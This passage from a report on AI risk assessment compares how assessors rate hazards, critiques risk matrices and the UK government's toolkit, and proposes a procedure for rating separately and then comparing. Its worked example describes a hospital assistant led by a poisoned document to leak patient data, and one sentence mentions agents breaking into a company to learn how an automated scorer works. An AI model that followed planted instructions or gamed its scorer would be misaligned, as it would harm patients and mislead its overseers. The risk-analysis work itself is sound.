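Lauridsen and colleagues consider the definition of the scenario the most important source of uncertainty. For example, all the teams studied a "catastrophic rupture" of the large refrigerated tank. Some took this to mean that all its contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof failed.

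For one of the pipes, such choices made two teams' estimates differ by a factor of about 3,500. Both teams assumed nearly the same rate of failure per metre, but one counted 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year and the other counted 800 metres in use all year. In the project's final summary, the highest estimate for this pipe is only six times the lowest, perhaps because the teams had agreed on more of the assumptions by then. Other differences came from the data. For instance, teams took different failure rates from the same source or left out the valves.

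The workbook should help with the largest of these causes, because it makes assessors write out each step of a scenario, but it can do less about missing data. The ammonia teams had failure records for pipes and tanks, while AI assessors often have only a short test and their own judgement, so it would be surprising if AI assessors agreed more closely than the ammonia teams did.

Assessors may also underestimate how far apart they are. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team stated a margin of error, and these margins were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A regulator who receives one assessment with a narrow margin therefore shouldn't assume a second team's estimate would fall within it. Touzet and colleagues recommend calibrating experts who estimate AI risks, which usually means testing them on questions with known answers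 to see how often they are overconfident.

### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

Assessors who agree on every rating can still rank the risks wrongly, because the risk matrix, the table that combines likelihood and severity, introduces errors. Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

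Suppose a matrix calls a chance above 50% "high" and a loss above $500,000 "high". A hazard that is high on both counts gets a high rating, one that is high on a single count gets a medium rating, and the rest get a low rating. The amounts here are invented:

| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| B | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

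A manager who follows the matrix will deal with B first, although A is more than twice as large. The problem is worst when the more serious accidents are also less likely. In this example, the chance of an accident falls by one percentage point for every extra $10,000 of loss. Every medium-rated hazard that fits this pattern has a smaller expected loss than every low-rated one, so the manager would do better to choose between them at random.

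Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's argument on real data in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* They rated 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as the argument requires, but the matrix put the larger risks in the higher category. It rated a smaller risk above a larger one only after they added hypothetical infections that followed the same pattern. However, the largest risk in the "low" category was 1,000 times the smallest. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

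The workbook's table can also rank two risks in the wrong order. A 1-in-90 chance of one death is LL-7 and HSL-1, which gives level 4. A 1-in-1,100 chance of 600 deaths is LL-5 and HSL-2, which gives level 3, even though the expected number of deaths is about 50 times higher. Deliberate caution about disasters can't explain this, because the accident that kills 600 gets the lower rating.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) proposes replacing matrices with ranges estimated in real units, such as dollars or deaths per year, and combined by computer simulation. This would avoid the reversals, but a simulation built on guesses could look more reliable than it is. A simpler improvement would be to write the estimated probability and harm next to the bands in the log and rank the scenarios by these estimates. Krisper also cites research showing that people avoid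 the ends of a scale. Two assessors might therefore both choose a middle band out of habit, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that the band is right.

### Shared blind spots

If all assessors work from the same list, they may all miss whatever it leaves out. Before July 2026, an assessor going through a list of dangerous abilities might well have written a scenario in which an agent breaks into another company to steal something. A scenario in which hundreds of agents break into another company mainly to learn how an automated scorer works would have taken more imagination. Separate assessors with their own methods would have had more chances to think of it.

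Wisakanto and colleagues reduce this danger by telling assessors to look beyond the workbook. They suggest consulting incident records, specialists, and lists from other fields, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that computer attackers use.

The common list is still useful, but assessors shouldn't begin with it. In the ammonia project, teams with quite different methods all found the main hazards, so assessors probably lose little by searching in their own way first. This evidence is only suggestive, because the hazards of storing ammonia are much better known than those of AI. Once assessors have written down their findings, they can check the list for hazards they missed.

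### Starting from the developer's ratings

A reviewer who reads "1 in 20" in the developer's log will probably ask whether that figure is reasonable, rather than work out their own, as they would have to if they saw only the evidence. People who see a figure before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A shared workbook could make this worse, because the developer's figure would already be in the field where the reviewer has to write.

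A reviewer can't repeat every test and has to rely on some of the developer's work. Reviewers who start from a developer's conclusion can still reject it, as METR did in May when it found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate. But METR was judging whether an argument supported its conclusion. A reviewer choosing between 1 in 20 and 1 in 8 has less basis for rejecting either figure, and may not notice being pulled towards the one they've already seen.

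The reviewer needs the developer's evidence but not its ratings, at least at first. The workbook's rule that team members make separate estimates before comparing them could also apply between organisations.

### Rating separately and then comparing

A procedure that deals with both objections could have six steps:

1. The assessors agree on the version of the system, the period and the maturity level.
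2. Each assessor searches for hazards alone, first without the workbook's list and then with it.
3. They combine their scenarios and write out the steps of each one.
4. Each assessor rates every step alone. The developer shares its evidence but holds back its ratings.
5. They compare the logs line by line. Anyone who changes an estimate gives a reason, and the log keeps the original.
6. The log records any remaining disagreement and the evidence that could settle it.

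Suppose three assessors apply this to the hospital assistant that reads a poisoned document. All three rate the harm HSL-1 and use a one-year period. The numbers are again invented, and the yearly chance is again calculated as if the documents were independent attempts.

| Estimate | Developer | Risk manager | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents in the year | 10 | 10 | 100 |
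| The assistant stores the document | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| It retrieves the document and follows the instructions | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| The outgoing check misses the leak | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| The leak costs at least $10 million | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance of such a leak in the year | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 400 | About 1 in 20 |
| Rating | LL-6, level 3 | LL-6, level 3 | LL-7, level 4 |

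The line-by-line comparison shows that the evaluator, whose rating is the outlier, differs from the developer only on the number of documents. The developer and the risk manager counted ten attackers, while the evaluator assumed that each attacker would send ten different documents. This is the same kind of misunderstanding as the ammonia teams had about the pipe. A majority vote on the ratings alone would settle on level 3 without revealing it. If the hospital's records show that attackers do send several documents each, all three should use 100. The developer's estimate then rises to about 1 in 20 and the risk manager's to about 1 in 40, and both move to level 4.

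The risk manager still disagrees with the other two about the outgoing check and the cost of a leak. This isn't visible in the final ratings because the two differences offset each other. If the risk manager is right about the check and the others are right about the cost, the chance of an expensive leak is about 22%. If it is the other way round, the chance is about 0.5%, which would bring the risk back to level 3. The log should therefore keep both estimates for each step and note that a trial with dummy patient records would show how often the check fails. Somebody could run that trial in an afternoon, but the cost of a leak would remain a matter of judgement.

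The procedure takes time. ASSURANCE took three years to cover one plant, which is far longer than the gap between major model releases. Assessors could limit the full comparison to the scenarios that at least one of them rated highly, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample could catch scenarios that were rated low only because everybody misunderstood them.

### The UK government's workbook

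The UK government published its own workbook on 8 September 2026 as part of the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). It is for teams in government departments that build, buy or use AI. They answer questions in nine categories, such as fairness, security and financial risk, then score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The workbook multiplies the two scores. CDDO's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a web version from the government's Central Digital and Data Office, gives the impact levels in pounds.

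| | UK toolkit | PRA for AI workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely band | Below 5% | Below 1 in 1 trillion |
| Smallest harm on the scale | A loss of less than £10,000 | One death or $10 million in damage |
| Worst financial band begins at | £1 million | $400 trillion |
| Combining the ratings | Multiplies two scores | Looks up two bands in a table |

The two scales hardly overlap, since any financial loss large enough to register in the PRA for AI workbook is already "catastrophic" in the UK toolkit. Two government teams using the toolkit could easily give an AI disaster the same score of 5 even if one put its chance at 1 in 25 and the other at 1 in 25 million, because both count as "rare". They would agree only because the scale is coarse, which wouldn't help someone assessing a frontier model. The toolkit wasn't made for that, and its low severity thresholds make more sense for a department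 worried about a few hours of downtime.

But it can misrank a department's own risks. An 85% chance of losing £60,000 scores 5 × 3 = 15, while a 4% chance of losing £20 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, even though its expected loss is larger (£800,000 compared with £51,000). According to Krisper, this happens because such scores only put things in order, so multiplying them has no defined meaning.

Teams can also follow the toolkit correctly and still disagree. If a risk has several outcomes, a team may either weight them or use the worst one. Suppose a "possible" failure (likelihood 3) would cost very little (impact 1) but badly damage public trust (impact 5). A team that weights the two outcomes equally gets a score of 9, and a team that uses the worst one gets 15. Departments may also weight whole categories according to their priorities, and can use an existing risk register instead of the workbook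 if it tracks enough information. The government encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it. Anyone comparing departments' entries will need to know which options each team chose.

### Common standards for reporting evaluations

A reporting standard for model evaluations would make a different part of the work consistent, because it covers the evidence and leaves the rating to the assessor. In the hospital example, a standard could require the red-teamers to state which version they tested, whether the safeguards were on, how long they had, how they chose the documents and what they counted as following an instruction. AEF-1 already covers some of the conditions for the test itself.

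With these details, two assessors would at least know that they were reading about the same test. They could still disagree about what it implies for a year of real attacks. Both could fill in the form correctly even if one called the two-day test "fair" and kept 1 in 20 while the other called it "weak" and wrote 1 in 5. Touzet and colleagues call for research on how well laboratory results predict real-world harm.
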